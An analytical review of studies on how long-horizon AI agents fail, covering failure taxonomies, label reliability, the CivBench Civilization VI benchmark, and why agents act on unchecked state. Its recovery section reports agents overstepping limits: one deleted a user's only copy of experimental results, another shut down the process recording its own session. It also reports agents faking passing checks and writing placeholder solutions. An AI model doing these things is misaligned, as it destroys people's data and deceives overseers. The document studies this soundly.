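Planning accounts for 24% of TRAVERSE's mistakes and about 57% of HORIZON's failures, but much of the gap may come from definitions. HORIZON counts a badly chosen action as a planning error even when the plan was sound, whereas TRAVERSE counts it as an action error. TRAVERSE's action and planning families together account for 69% of its mistakes. The difference over memory is harder to explain by definitions, because memory limitation alone accounts for about 11% of HORIZON's failures, while TRAVERSE's whole memory family accounts for only 1.2% of its mistakes. The two studies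 used different agents and tasks, so each figure could be right for its own runs.

### After the first mistake

Agents went on to solve the task in 30.5% of the runs in which they made a mistake. In 38.5% of those runs, their later reasoning never acknowledged the mistake. Agents recovered much more often in software repair (72%), where failing tests and error messages often exposed the problem, than on the command line (19%). The overall recovery rate is low largely because the collection contains far more command-line runs. With equal numbers of runs from these two domains, it would be about 46%.

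In both software repair and command-line work, agents that noticed a mistake recovered about as often as those that didn't. This seems to conflict with Rahman and colleagues' view that reliability depends on catching the first mistake, although an outside warning might help more because it could come earlier or be more specific than the agent's own realisation. They describe the findings on recovery and detection as "directional". In about 43% of failed runs, the annotators found no single step at which things went wrong.

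Agents also tend to make mistakes in succession. In software repair, they make mistakes in 3.0% of steps that follow a correct step and 40.4% of steps that follow a mistake. In command-line tasks, the figures are 5.3% and 58.1%. A step is 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong after a mistake as after a correct step. Rahman and colleagues interpret this as errors spreading.

But differences between runs could produce the same pattern without any spreading. Suppose agents get 1% of steps wrong in nine runs out of ten and 50% wrong in the tenth, and that within each run, every step is independent of the one before. In this hypothetical case, about 43% of mistakes and 3.6% of correct steps would be followed by a mistake, a twelvefold difference, because most mistakes occur in the bad runs. The judge model's labels are better evidence of spreading, as they class 42% of the mistakes in the first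 third of a run as cascades, and 61% in the last third.

Some runs caused harm and still passed. In one, an agent ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of weeks of experimental results. In another, an agent shut down the process that was recording its own session. An audit by a judge model found 65 unsafe actions in the whole collection, none of them necessary for the task and 75% of them irreversible.

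Irreversible destruction was rare in runs that passed. Of roughly 1,150 such runs, one judge model found it in three and another found it in fourteen. Human labelers had marked more than half of the 65 unsafe actions as correct steps. This is probably because a step counts as a mistake only if it leads away from the solution, and deleting somebody's data doesn't do that if the task doesn't need the data.

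The audit also found agents that wrote placeholder solutions or faked a passing check, most often in open-ended scientific work, where no automatic check would catch them.

### Discovering hidden rules

*UltraHorizon* (Luo, Zhang et al., 2025) tested five models in three invented worlds whose rules the models had to work out. One is a grid of letters, each with a hidden effect on the player's score or energy. Another transforms sequences of letters by five hidden rules, and the third is a laboratory for breeding alien organisms with three sets of genes. Agents typically made more than 60 tool calls per run, and more than 400 in the longest setting. Human participants scored higher than all five models, which are now old.

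Luo and colleagues attribute the failures to two causes. "In-context locking" means that an agent sticks to its early ideas or habits, and "foundational capability gaps" are weaknesses in reasoning, memory, tool use or planning. Below these causes, they list eight types of visible error according to the abstract, or nine according to the introduction.

As evidence of locking, Luo and colleagues show that one model's token entropy falls over a run until shortly before the end. Token entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next words, so a fall means that the model's choices became more predictable. This could happen because the agent was stuck, but also because it had learned something or was filling in the same form repeatedly.

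Luo and colleagues also tested whether length itself was the problem by hiding between one and five rules in the grid. GLM-4.5's score fell from 34.4% of the available points with one rule to 5.62% with five, which they take as a sign that long horizons are the main obstacle. However, each added rule also adds 20 available points, and the percentage fell because the agent earned about as many points as before out of a larger total. It earned the equivalent of 0.34 rules per run when there was one to find, and 0.28 when there were two, three, four or five.

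The evidence that some agents stop too early is more convincing. When Luo and colleagues let agents decide how long to explore, DeepSeek-V3 submitted its account of alien genetics after about 12 tool calls, compared with 71 when the number of experiments was fixed. But forcing agents to continue did not reliably help. GLM-4.5's score on the grid peaked at 125 steps and was slightly lower at 150. Clearing GLM-4.5's context when it was nearly full and telling the model to reread its own notes worked better than allowing more steps.

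### What recurs and what has no category

Albayaydh and colleagues reviewed 27 papers from 2023 to 2026, collected more than sixty named types of failure, and merged them into six groups: faulty tool calls, planning under several constraints, decline over long tasks, poor coordination between agents, unsafe behaviour, and invalid measurement, which is a problem with the tests rather than the agents. Faulty tool calls, bad planning and trouble keeping track over long runs also appear in HORIZON and TRAVERSE, so these groups recur most clearly. There is less evidence on coordination and safety, with two papers focused on each.

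Separate teams arrived at similar distinctions, which Albayaydh and colleagues find somewhat reassuring, but the teams read each other's work. Wang and colleagues and Rahman and colleagues both drew on earlier studies to draft their categories, and their definitions of an environment failure use the same three verbs: the environment changes, degrades or behaves "stochastically" (unpredictably). Some of the agreement also comes from merging the types into six groups, which removes many of the disagreements. Albayaydh and colleagues call their work a narrative synthesis, not a systematic review, and accept that others might draw the boundaries differently.

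The schemes differ in how they classify failures where an agent assumes the state of its environment without checking it. HORIZON splits them between environment, as with the agent that never re-reads the renamed columns, and false assumption, as with an agent that guesses who owns a file. TRAVERSE calls this type "unchecked state" and puts it in the tool and environment family. But if an agent orders paper at last week's price, a labeller could also choose "false assumption" or "unjustified leap" from the reasoning family, or "no verification" from the verification family. UltraHorizon has no matching type, and its closest is in-context locking. The synthesis puts agents that invent missing values under tool calls and agents that proceed on unwarranted assumptions under safety.

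TRAVERSE also leaves out many cases where an agent acts without checking the current state. Ordering an item without checking its price doesn't count as a mistake if the price hasn't changed. Even if it has, an annotator could decide that relying on last week's price was reasonable given the evidence the agent had.

None of the three schemes has a category for unowned commitments. The closest types in TRAVERSE are "forgot a sub-goal", where an agent drops a goal it had set for itself, and "premature 'done'", where it stops while work clearly remains. In HORIZON, an unowned commitment would probably count as a planning error or catastrophic forgetting.

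When an agent fails to do something it said it would do, researchers can classify the failure as another kind of error. In one of HORIZON's short example runs, a web agent finds the total of a cancelled order, $365.42, and writes that it will report the figure after visiting the Video Games page. It visits the page but never reports the total, and it hits the limit of 60 steps. Wang and colleagues classify the run as history error accumulation.

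That agent was still running and could have kept its promise, but the agent in the paper order promises to confirm the delivery and then stops. Every step it took may be correct, in which case a scheme that classifies mistaken steps or failed runs has nothing to classify. CivBench's labels do cover commitments.

### How far to trust the labels

Researchers usually measure agreement between labellers with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

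$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two labellers agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. If they agree on 80% of cases and chance would give 50%, kappa is 0.6. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Wang and colleagues had two experts label 40 failed runs with HORIZON's categories, and the experts agreed with a kappa of 0.61. The paper's judge model reached a kappa of 0.84 with one human annotator. The model could therefore reproduce one person's labels, but another expert would often have labeled the runs differently. The sample of 40 runs is also very small. If chance agreement were about a third, the uncertainty on 0.61 would be roughly 0.2 in either direction. A sample of this size would probably contain no cases of history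 error accumulation.

HORIZON's examples suggest why the experts disagreed. A robot agent must put a block into a bowl of a different colour but puts it into one of the same colour. The paper uses this failure to illustrate two categories, "instruction" and "false assumption".

The human labels in TRAVERSE are more reliable, with a kappa of 0.77 on whether a run contains a mistake and 0.73 on which step contains the first one. In the science runs, however, the annotation screen showed a judge model's suggestions, which may have led the two annotators to choose the same step.

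The types are less reliable, because their agreement figures compare two judge models from Google's Gemini series rather than people. The models' agreement was 0.66 on the family, 0.64 on root or cascade, and only 0.30 on the exact type. It was just 0.81 even on whether a mistake fell in the first, middle or last third of a run, which only requires counting steps. Rahman and colleagues sensibly draw no conclusions from single types, so TRAVERSE can't show how common unchecked state is, even among mistakes. The better agreement on families doesn't help much when the plausible labels for one act belong to three families.

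Judge models are even worse at finding mistakes that nobody has marked for them. Rahman and colleagues gave six large models 1,423 of the runs and asked for the first mistake in each. The best model for each kind of task found it in 26.8% of failed runs in software repair, 32.3% on the command line, and 63.2% in science, where the runs were much shorter. The models often came close. GPT-5.5's score in software repair rose from 21.9% to 48.7% when answers within three steps of the right one counted as correct.

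Rahman and colleagues consider it easier for the models to tell whether a run failed at all. They measure this with F1, which combines the share of flagged runs that really failed with the share of failed runs that the model flagged. The best models scored 88% on the command line and 70% in software repair. But flagging every run would score 86% and 68%, because three-quarters of the command-line runs and half of the software runs had failed.

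A specialised model may do better. Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a small model with 4 billion parameters, to label each step of a run as correct or mistaken. Over 90% of the steps in its training data are correct, so a model could score well by approving everything. To prevent this, they scored its labels on failed runs by

$$R_{\text{step}} = R_c \cdot R_i$$

where $R_c$ is the share of correct steps that it approves and $R_i$ is the share of mistaken steps that it catches. Approving everything makes $R_i$ zero, and so the whole product.

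Rahman and colleagues report that Scout finds first mistakes better than the large models do. They also used it to choose the best of several attempts at each task, which raised success from 81.8% to 90.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and from 75.6% to 78.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs. The larger gain is seven or eight of 89 tasks, and Scout was trained mostly on command-line runs. On biological data analysis, which was not in its training data, success rose from 50.1% to 53.2%. Scout labels steps only as correct or mistaken, so its labels would not settle the disputes over types of failure.

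### Shares and failure rates

Even perfect labels would not show how often an agent fails. If mistakes of type $j$ occur $r_j$ times per task on average, their share of all mistakes is

$$\text{share}_j = \frac{r_j}{\sum_i r_i}$$

and the share changes whenever any of the other rates does. Suppose an agent makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 paper orders, and 40 of them are orders at an outdated price. A new version cuts the other 60 mistakes to 20. Outdated prices now make up 67% of its mistakes instead of 40%, although they still affect 4% of orders.

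The same effect appears in HORIZON's results. Planning errors affected about 57% of all web runs and 55% of all robot runs. They look like a bigger problem for the robots when measured as a share of failures (94.9%, compared with 74.9% for the web tasks), because web agents failed more often overall.

TRAVERSE's shares are even less like a rate per task, because they count mistakes instead of runs. An agent that repeats a rejected command twenty times adds twenty mistakes to the action family, while one that wrongly assumes a price and stops adds one to another family. Scout's training data, which come from the same collection, average 7.5 mistaken steps per flawed command-line run and 2.8 per flawed software run. Almost 90% of the mistaken steps in those data come from command-line runs, so the shares mostly describe command-line work.

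Researchers also can't calculate a rate per opportunity from labelled mistakes, because these leave out orders where the agent checked the price and orders where it didn't check but the price happened to be right.

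## What did agents playing Civilization VI fail to check and fail to do?

CivBench's logs hold every tool call from complete games of Civilization VI, so anyone can count an agent's queries without first labelling its mistakes. Andrews and colleagues used the logs to study how often agents check how close their rivals are to winning, and how often they follow their own written plans.

### What the agent sees

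In Civilization VI, each player builds a civilization over hundreds of turns by founding cities, researching technologies, trading, negotiating and fighting. A player can win through science, culture, conquest, religion or diplomacy, or by having the highest score when the turns run out. A player can therefore be ahead by most measures and still lose to a rival who has made steady progress towards a different kind of victory.

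A CivBench game can last more than 300 turns and take thousands of tool calls. The agent has 76 tools, 27 of which read the game's state. According to *civ6-mcp*, the project's entry in Glama's directory of MCP servers, when the agent calls a tool, an MCP server writes a short program, runs it inside the game through a debugging port and returns the result as text. The server describes the game by fixed rules, so the same state always produces the same text.

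In an example from Andrews and colleagues, an agent playing Scythia asks for an overview on turn 87 and gets a few lines about its gold, its research and the civilizations' scores. It then lists its units and learns that a barbarian warrior is three tiles from an undefended settler, the unit it needs to found its next city. It orders a horse archer to shoot the barbarian, whose health falls from 100 to 53, and ends the turn without checking how close Babylon, the leader on points, is to winning. Skipping that check is reasonable on any single turn, but after a few dozen such turns the agent's information about its rivals is badly out of date.

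The designers call this dependence on queries the "sensorium effect". The agent's instructions include the blunt warning "You only know what you explicitly query".

The effect is weaker for information that the server provides without being asked. At the end of every turn, it reports damaged units, finished construction and threats near the agent's cities. When the agent lists its units or resources, the text also marks urgent problems. But the agent has to call a separate tool, `get_victory_progress`, to learn how close a distant rival is to winning. Agents are therefore most likely to miss slow developments far away.

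### The playbook and the diary

Every agent gets the same playbook, more than 200 lines of guidance that the designers refined over ten games. It instructs agents to make three queries every 20 turns, covering relations with other civilizations, progress towards all six kinds of victory, and the spread of religions. It also warns that a religious victory is invisible to an agent that doesn't check for it.

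This is more advice than orders. Earlier versions had firm triggers, such as a rule that an agent with more than 500 gold should spend some before ending its turn. The designers softened these to let agents behave more naturally. The description of the `get_victory_progress` tool, as listed on Glama, also recommends calling it every 20 to 30 turns. If the tested version had the same wording, an agent that checked every 30 turns was following the tool's description but checking less often than the advice recommended.

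To end a turn, the agent has to fill in a diary with five fields: what happened, how it stands against its rivals, any trouble with the tools, its plans, and its predictions. The plans should be concrete actions for the next 5 to 10 turns. The agent writes the diary before the other players move, so a plan can be out of date by its next turn.

The diary also serves as the agent's memory. When the harness shortens a long conversation, the agent can call `get_diary` to recover what it wrote, but by default the tool returns only the last five entries. A plan for ten turns ahead can be missing from those five entries by the time it is due, unless the agent has repeated it in a later entry.

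Civilization VI also suits this kind of test because players have written guides to it for a decade, and language models have probably been trained on many of them. Ignorance of cultural victories is therefore unlikely to be the reason an agent neglects its rivals' progress.

### Three wins in 23 games

Andrews and colleagues analysed 23 runs from April 2026: eight each with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, six with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and one with Kimi-K2.5. They included only runs that used the fixed versions of the scenario, playbook and harness, reached a natural end or the turn limit, and had complete logs. Under the rule in the released dataset's description on Hugging Face, a run instead needs at least ten turns, no failed launch, and no reloading of saved games to undo bad results. Selecting runs by that rule may produce a different set.

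Claude won two games, Gemini won one, and the other two models won none. Andrews and colleagues present the runs as a pilot and decline to rank the models. That is the right decision, because if all four models were equally good, results at least this uneven would still occur about half the time (p = 0.53). The 95% intervals, calculated here from the paper's counts, are 7% to 59% for Claude's long-run win rate and 0% to 32% for GPT-5.4's.

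Scores depend heavily on the opponents and on how long the game lasts. Andrews and colleagues divide the agent's final score by the winner's to make games comparable. Even so, an agent that survives to turn 326 against a strong Korea can get a lower result than one whose game ends at turn 230 against weaker rivals. Comparing unadjusted scores at a fixed turn removes the effect of game length, but not that of the opponents. At turn 150, Gemini averaged 416 points, Claude 394 and GPT-5.4 320, each give or take about 85. This suggests that GPT-5.4 developed more slowly, but six to eight games per model are too few to be confident.

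The paper also estimates how much of the variation in thirteen measures is between models rather than between games played by the same model. The estimate is 72% for the share of the map explored by turn 100. For most of the other measures, including the final number of cities, gold and military strength, it is close to zero or negative, which means that a model's games differed from each other about as much as they differed from another model's games. Even the exploration result (p = 0.0065) just misses the usual stricter threshold of about 0.004 for testing thirteen measures at once.

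It is also hard to tell whether three wins in 23 games is a poor record, because an average player facing several rivals loses most of the time. The Civilization V benchmark included the game's own AI and a player that chose at random, for comparison. Andrews and colleagues did not test a scripted player in the agents' seat, so nobody knows how many of these games a simple program would have won.

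### How often agents checked

Since outcomes reveal little at this scale, most of the paper's evidence comes from the tool calls. Its first trace metric is the Proactive Monitoring Rate, the share of an agent's calls that look up strategic information such as rivals' progress:

$$\text{PMR} = \frac{\text{strategic monitoring calls}}{\text{all calls} - \text{infrastructure calls}}$$

Infrastructure calls keep the game running and have little to do with playing it. The rate ranged from 0.96% to 2.13% across the four models and did not rise towards the end of the game, when a rival's victory is most likely to be close.

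The low percentage is hard to interpret because an agent that followed the playbook exactly would also have a low rate. In a hypothetical game of 300 turns with ten calls per turn, making the three checkpoint queries every 20 turns would take 45 of 3,000 calls, or 1.5%. If only those queries counted as monitoring, that agent's rate would fall in the middle of the observed range. The rate also drops when an agent moves more units, even if it checks on its rivals just as often, because every order adds to the total number of calls.

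Agents checked victory progress every 30 to 75 turns, although the playbook advises every 20. Over 300 turns, that is four to ten checks instead of fifteen. An agent that checked about every 30 turns did so only slightly less often than the tool's description recommends, but one that waited 75 turns went a quarter of the game without updated information.

On average, the agents did meet the playbook's target of four or five cities by turn 100. The Claude and GPT-5.4 agents averaged 4.67 and the Gemini agents 4.00. The advice to expand may be easier to remember because the agents deal with their cities constantly, or they might have built that many cities without any advice. Experiments in other environments give better evidence on why agents skip checks.

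### The last twenty turns

Andrews and colleagues then looked at whether infrequent checks left agents uninformed shortly before they lost. They call a defeat detectable if `get_victory_progress` would have shown, at least 20 turns before the end, that a rival threatened to win. All 20 defeats were detectable. In eight of them, the agent did not call `get_victory_progress` during the last 20 turns.

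| Model | Games | Wins | Detectable defeats | Defeats without a query in the last 20 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| All | 23 | 3 | 20 | 8 |

An earlier version of the abstract by Andrews and colleagues gave the figure as seven of 20. The difference is one game, which in a sample this small moves the result from 35% to 40%.

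The eight games make up 40% of the 20 defeats. If those 20 are a random sample of such defeats, the 95% interval around 40% runs from about 22% to 61%. This calculation is not from the paper. The true range is probably wider, because most of the games share one scenario and several share a model.

The second concerns how many missed windows to expect from the gaps alone. Suppose an agent checks every $d$ turns, where $d$ is at least 20, and the game ends at a random point in that cycle. The chance that no check falls in the last 20 turns is

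$$P(\text{miss}) = 1 - \frac{20}{d}$$

An agent that checks every 30 turns, as the tool's description allows, would miss the window 33% of the time, and one that checks every 75 turns would miss it 73% of the time. The observed miss rate of 40% corresponds to a check about every 33 turns. That is roughly what one would expect from agents at the more careful end of the range, so the missed windows add little to the finding that the gaps between checks were long.

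An agent that missed the window may also still have known about the threat. The paper's rule counts a miss even if the agent checked 25 turns before the end, saw that a rival was close to winning, and spent the remaining turns trying to stop it. The agent could also have learned about a religious threat from `get_religion_spread`, which reports the religions closest to winning. The rule can also be too lenient, since it counts a query one turn before defeat as a check, when it is probably too late to help.

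Andrews and colleagues counted missed windows only in defeats, so their figures don't show whether agents that checked more often did better. The three winners may have gone just as long without checking. In 12 of the 20 defeats, the agent did query victory progress in the last 20 turns. Andrews and colleagues say that their results do not establish that more monitoring would have prevented any defeat. A direct test would run the same scenario with a harness that queries victory progress automatically every 20 turns and compare the results with those of agents that decide for themselves when to query.

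### The bombing of Toulouse

In *I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run. It Built a Nuke* (June 2026), Liam Wilkinson (writing as LiamWilko), who built the interface and co-wrote the paper, describes a game in which an agent noticed a threat far too late. By the middle of the game, the agent was ahead. It had the strongest trade network on the map and allies on every border, and it was close to a diplomatic victory.

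Meanwhile, French culture had been spreading into every city on the map for about a hundred turns. A civilization wins through culture by attracting enough tourists from abroad, and `get_victory_progress` reports those numbers for every civilization. By the time the agent recognised the danger, it had no peaceful way left to stop France, and every countermeasure it tried failed. On turn 305, it destroyed Toulouse with two nuclear weapons. France still won, through a different type of victory from the one the agent was trying to block.

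The game shows the harm of checking late, but it also suggests that a 20-turn warning might be of little use. After a hundred turns of French tourism, the agent needed to have checked much earlier, when it could still have invested in its own culture or changed its alliances. Even this is partly guesswork, because an earlier check would have helped only if the agent had responded well. Its responses were failing by the end, and France won a different kind of victory from the one the agent was concentrating on.

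A single game also can't show how often this happens, and Wilkinson, who built the test, probably chose this one because it is a good story. He became interested in long-horizon tests through building AI for government. An earlier benchmark of his asked 3,497 multiple-choice questions about British legislation and procedure. GPT-5 answered 99.26% correctly, and Wilkinson concluded that the quiz had measured recall. He wanted to know instead whether a model could keep to a plan over hundreds of decisions and notice when circumstances had changed.

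### Plans in the diary

The second trace metric concerns commitments. Andrews and colleagues define the "reflection-action gap" as agents' tendency to state concrete commitments in their planning notes without carrying them out. To measure it, they take the commitments from the planning field of a diary entry and check what the agent did over the next $K$ turns. If $Y$ commitments were carried out, $P$ were partly carried out and $N$ were not, the score is

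$$\text{RAG@}K = \frac{Y + 0.5P}{Y + P + N}$$

Despite the name, a higher score is better: an agent that does everything it planned gets 100%.

In its diary for turn 87, the Scythian agent commits to finishing off the barbarian, moving the settler east, and founding a city on a particular tile on turn 89. In an invented continuation, the agent kills the barbarian, but the settler turns back halfway and never founds a city. The kill counts as 1, the partial move as 0.5 and the missing city as 0, so RAG@10 is (1 + 0.5 + 0) / 3, or 50%.

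| Score | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAG@5 | 33.6% | 44.1% | 50.0% | 40.8% |
| RAG@10 | 48.2% | 63.2% | 65.8% | 57.7% |
| RAG@20 | 57.3% | 66.9% | 68.4% | 63.4% |

The playbook asks for plans covering 5 to 10 turns, so some commitments are not yet due after five turns, and RAG@10 is the fairest of the three scores. The 20-turn score shows whether agents were merely late. Allowing 20 turns instead of ten raises the overall score by less than six points, which recovers only about 13% of the credit missing at ten turns, so agents mostly did not catch up. After 20 turns, 27.5% of the commitments remained undone and another 18.3% were only partly done.

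These figures are based on 142 commitments from 27 diary entries in 13 runs. The 23 games must have produced thousands of entries. Andrews and colleagues chose entries to cover the early, middle and late game rather than drawing them at random. They had planned to use 35, but one contained no plan, and the labelling model's output was unreadable for seven others. Six of those seven came from GPT-5.4, and leaving them out could distort its score if, for example, its longest plans were the hardest to process.

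The sample also appears uneven, with 68 commitments for GPT-5.4, 55 for Claude and 19 for Gemini, based on the reported percentages. Gemini's lead could depend on a few entries, and the models' confidence intervals overlap. Those intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat commitments from the same game as independent. An agent that abandons a war, for example, may drop five related plans at once.

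The labels look fairly reliable. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extracted the commitments and classified what became of them. One of the researchers independently labelled 100 and agreed with the model on 92% of them (kappa 0.87). The labels for 5 and 20 turns have less support because Andrews and colleagues derived them partly from the 10-turn labels. They also point out that a Claude model might favour another Claude model. There is no sign of this, since the Claude agent got the lowest score, but a different labeller could have scored it even lower.

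### Broken promises and changed plans

Good agreement on the labels doesn't show whether an unfulfilled commitment is a failure. In the invented continuation above, the settler might have turned back because the agent forgot about it, or because a second barbarian appeared on the road. Turning back would be a mistake in the first case and sensible in the second, but the score is 50% in both. Andrews and colleagues acknowledge that RAG cannot distinguish poor follow-through from sensible replanning, and that it may penalise agents for not fulfilling commitments that have become impossible.

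If the agent decides on turn 90 that a better site for its city lies to the north, its plan from turn 87 still counts against it. This is a serious problem in a game where several rivals move between any two of the agent's turns, and the diary makes it worse because the agent writes a new plan every turn and can improve on the last one. A player who never reconsidered anything could get a higher score while playing worse. Nobody has measured what share of their written ten-turn plans good human players carry out, and it could well be far below 100%. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the gap reflects neglect.

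The diary also prompts the promises that RAG counts. An agent has to fill in the planning field on every turn, even when it has no definite plan, and it may write down ambitions it would never have stated unprompted. Andrews and colleagues accept this drawback in order to have explicit statements to compare with actions. RAG therefore measures how agents treat plans they were told to write in a private diary, with no user waiting for the result, and doesn't measure how they treat promises to users.

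Andrews and colleagues interpret the long gaps between checks and the unfulfilled plans as departures from instructions, not as a lack of ability. This is clearly right in one sense, because the agents had the tools, knew how to use them and sometimes did. But an agent that can call a tool may still be unable to remember, in the middle of a war on turn 180, that a check is due. An agent that consistently lost track of such things would lack an ability that long tasks require, and its logs would look just like those of an agent that remembered the advice and ignored it. Reminders could help to distinguish the two. If an agent starts checking on time once the harness prompts it, forgetting is the likelier explanation, whereas an agent that ignores the prompts too has some other problem. Andrews and colleagues suggest related experiments, including removing the diary, tracking commitments from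 turn to turn and enforcing the monitoring schedule, but have not yet run controlled versions of them.

Some of the existing data could also give a clearer answer. The paper's examples of commitments that agents failed to carry out within ten turns include "Build campuses in new cities", "Found second city" and "Check victory progress". An agent can have good reasons to delay a campus (a district for science) or a second city, but checking victory progress takes a single call and no rival can block it. If RAG counted only commitments like checking victory progress, it would include far fewer cases, but the failures would be much harder to attribute to replanning.

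## Why do agents act on state they have not checked?

The CivBench agents went 30 to 75 turns between checks on their rivals, although a check took a single call and used no game resources. The logs don't show why. An agent might decide a check isn't worth making, not know what to ask, lose earlier results from its context, or plan so badly that it never gets to the check. Experiments in other environments provide evidence about all four explanations, though few vary only one factor at a time.

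### Four cases

An agent may act on a wrong fact even after checking the state. Suppose the firm in the paper example wants 16 boxes in its stockroom and has six, so the agent should order ten. The agent can get the order wrong in four ways.

| Case | What the agent does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Never queried | It takes "12 boxes" from last week's notes and orders four | The trajectory has no stock query before the order |
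| Queried, but since changed | It reads "6 boxes", spends 150 steps on other jobs and orders ten, although a colleague has meanwhile taken four | The trajectory has a correct stock query, and the stockroom's log has a later change |
| Misread | It reads "6 boxes (30 reams)", takes 30 as the number of boxes and orders none | The number in the tool's result differs from the one in the agent's reasoning |
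| Assumed success | It orders ten, gets the reply "request received" and records them as on their way, but the supplier rejects the order | The trajectory has no call that reads the order back, and the supplier has no such order |

A reviewer can find a missing query or a misreading from the trajectory alone. But the trajectory contains only what the agent observed, so to find an outdated result or a rejected order, the reviewer has to compare it with the environment's records.

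An analyst also needs the exact prompt that the model received when it placed the order. If the harness replaced earlier history with a summary that left out the stock level, an agent that queried the level at step 3 may no longer have it at step 150. If the harness puts the stock level into every prompt, a missing query doesn't show that the agent lacked that information.

Strictly speaking, a misread result is a failed check rather than unchecked state. It leads to the same wrong order as the other cases, but more frequent queries wouldn't prevent it, so it is worth treating separately.

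### Paying for information

If a query always returns the right answer, it is worth making when the loss it can be expected to prevent exceeds its cost:

$$q \cdot L > c$$

Here $q$ is the chance that the agent's current belief is wrong, $L$ is the loss from acting on a wrong belief, and $c$ is the cost of the query. Suppose the supplier raises the price before one in fifty orders, and the firm could save £50 each time by buying elsewhere. Checking the price before every order then saves £1 per order on average, while the extra pass through the loop probably costs a few pence. An agent that skips the check is making a mistake, even though the price it has is usually right.

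*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) uses a grid game to study how agents choose whether to look before they act. The agent must collect three keys and leave through a door, but it sees only the 5-by-5 area around it. It can scan, which widens the view for one step, or measure, which reveals hidden cells nearby. Both use up energy, and moves fail more often when energy is low.

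The agent can't fully rely on its observations or actions. Depending on the game, up to 20% of the cells in view are wrong or unreadable, and up to 10% of moves fail. Some tiles follow undisclosed rules and may produce a key, a hazard or nothing. Hazards spread, conditions change every 25 steps, and the game moves the agent elsewhere every 50. The agent's abilities change every 100 steps, so its moves may fail more often or its scans may use more resources.

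Five models each played 50 games on each of three grid sizes. The totals in the last column are calculated here.

| Model | 6×6 | 8×8 | 10×10 | All 150 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48% | 42% | 32% | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% | 28% | 38% | 39% |
| GPT-5.2 | 48% | 40% | 26% | 38% |
| GPT-5 mini | 34% | 22% | 30% | 29% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2% | 0% | 0% | 1% |

Gemini 3 Pro won most often on the smallest and largest grids but came third on the middle one. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka attribute such reversals to strategies that suit some conditions better than others. The reversals could equally be chance. A win rate near 40% over 50 games has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, and the top three models finished within four wins of each other over 150 games.

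Gathering more information went together with shorter wins, but not with more wins. GPT-5 mini scanned and measured much more than the other models in the early steps. Its winning games were the shortest on every grid, averaging 23, 32 and 42 steps, compared with 35, 51 and 85 for GPT-5.2. But it won fewer games than GPT-5.2 or either Gemini model, and its short wins may be misleading, because an agent that wins only the easy games will look efficient. Qwen3 hardly scanned or measured anything, used its energy to interact with tiles, and won one game in 150. It also ran without extended reasoning, so skipped checks may not be the main reason it lost.

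The four stronger models did most of their scanning and measuring at the start and then almost stopped, although the game kept changing and the changes appeared in its event log. This resembles the agent that reads the stock level once and orders 150 steps later. Stopping may have been sensible here, because every move also showed the agent its new surroundings without a separate scan. The results also provide little evidence about how agents cope when their own abilities change, since most winning games probably ended before step 100.

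Another test suggests that agents check more when they can see that something is missing. When Pezeshkpour and Hruschka raised the share of hidden cells and switched off the other difficulties, GPT-5 mini went from never measuring to measuring 2.6 times per game, and it won much more often at the highest setting. The map marks hidden cells, whereas an outdated price looks like a current one. But each setting had only five games, so a single win changes the win rate by 20 percentage points.

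The study never varied how much agents had to give up for a scan, so it can't show how much that deters them from looking. CivBench is better evidence that other factors also matter, because its agents neglected checks that required them to give up almost nothing.

### Knowing what to look for

Agents in CivBench made queries late even though their playbook listed them, which suggests that the problem is not simply that agents don't know what to ask. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI capabilities, tested the value of advice in Earthborne Rangers, a card-based board game. It chose the game partly for its obscurity, since models are unlikely to have learned good play in training.

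Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) describes a test in which agents played the opening of the game repeatedly, kept notes, and tried to complete as many of 21 objectives as possible in the last fifth of their attempts. In a second version, they also received a guide with all the advice that one experienced player could think of. The guide added between 2 and 3.5 objectives, depending on the model, but all three models remained far below an expert's 20.

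Much of the agents' difficulty was in using information they already had. Threats in the game cause fatigue, which removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. An expert loses about 0.6 cards to fatigue per round and gets about 15 rounds a day, while a player acting at random loses 3.5 cards per round. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards per round and got fewer than eight rounds a day, because they often pursued objectives without first dealing with the threats in front of them.

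Later in July 2026, Epoch AI switched to a guide that recommends a specific deck and lists the steps to follow, and it reports a larger gain than with the earlier advice. That fits an agent that has trouble acting on general advice at the right moment, but not one that merely lacks the advice. But the guide covers the whole game, so none of the gain can be attributed specifically to better checking.

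The best agents have since improved a lot. According to Epoch AI's page for the test, *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, leading models now score above the median human player on average and occasionally match the best. GPT-6 Astra's jump in score relied on a card that avoids much of the game's fatigue and travel, and Epoch AI has since banned the card. Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with ten attempts than with two, whereas in July models had learned little or nothing from practice.

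### Lost context and weak planning

An agent can also ask the right question and later lose track of the answer. *LUMINA* (Rakhsha, Hehn and colleagues, 2026) separated losing track from planning badly by giving agents perfect help with each. Its three puzzles are simple enough for a program to work out the best move at any point. In ListWorld, the agent deletes items from a list by position, and each deletion shifts the items after it. In TreeWorld, it searches a branching structure for a value, opening one node at a time. In GridWorld, it crosses a map while avoiding holes.

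Planning help described the next small subtask on an optimal route to the goal. State help summarised the current situation, such as the agent's position. The researchers could also delete the earlier history, leaving only that summary. They ran Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters under all six workable combinations and compared how often the agents solved the puzzles.

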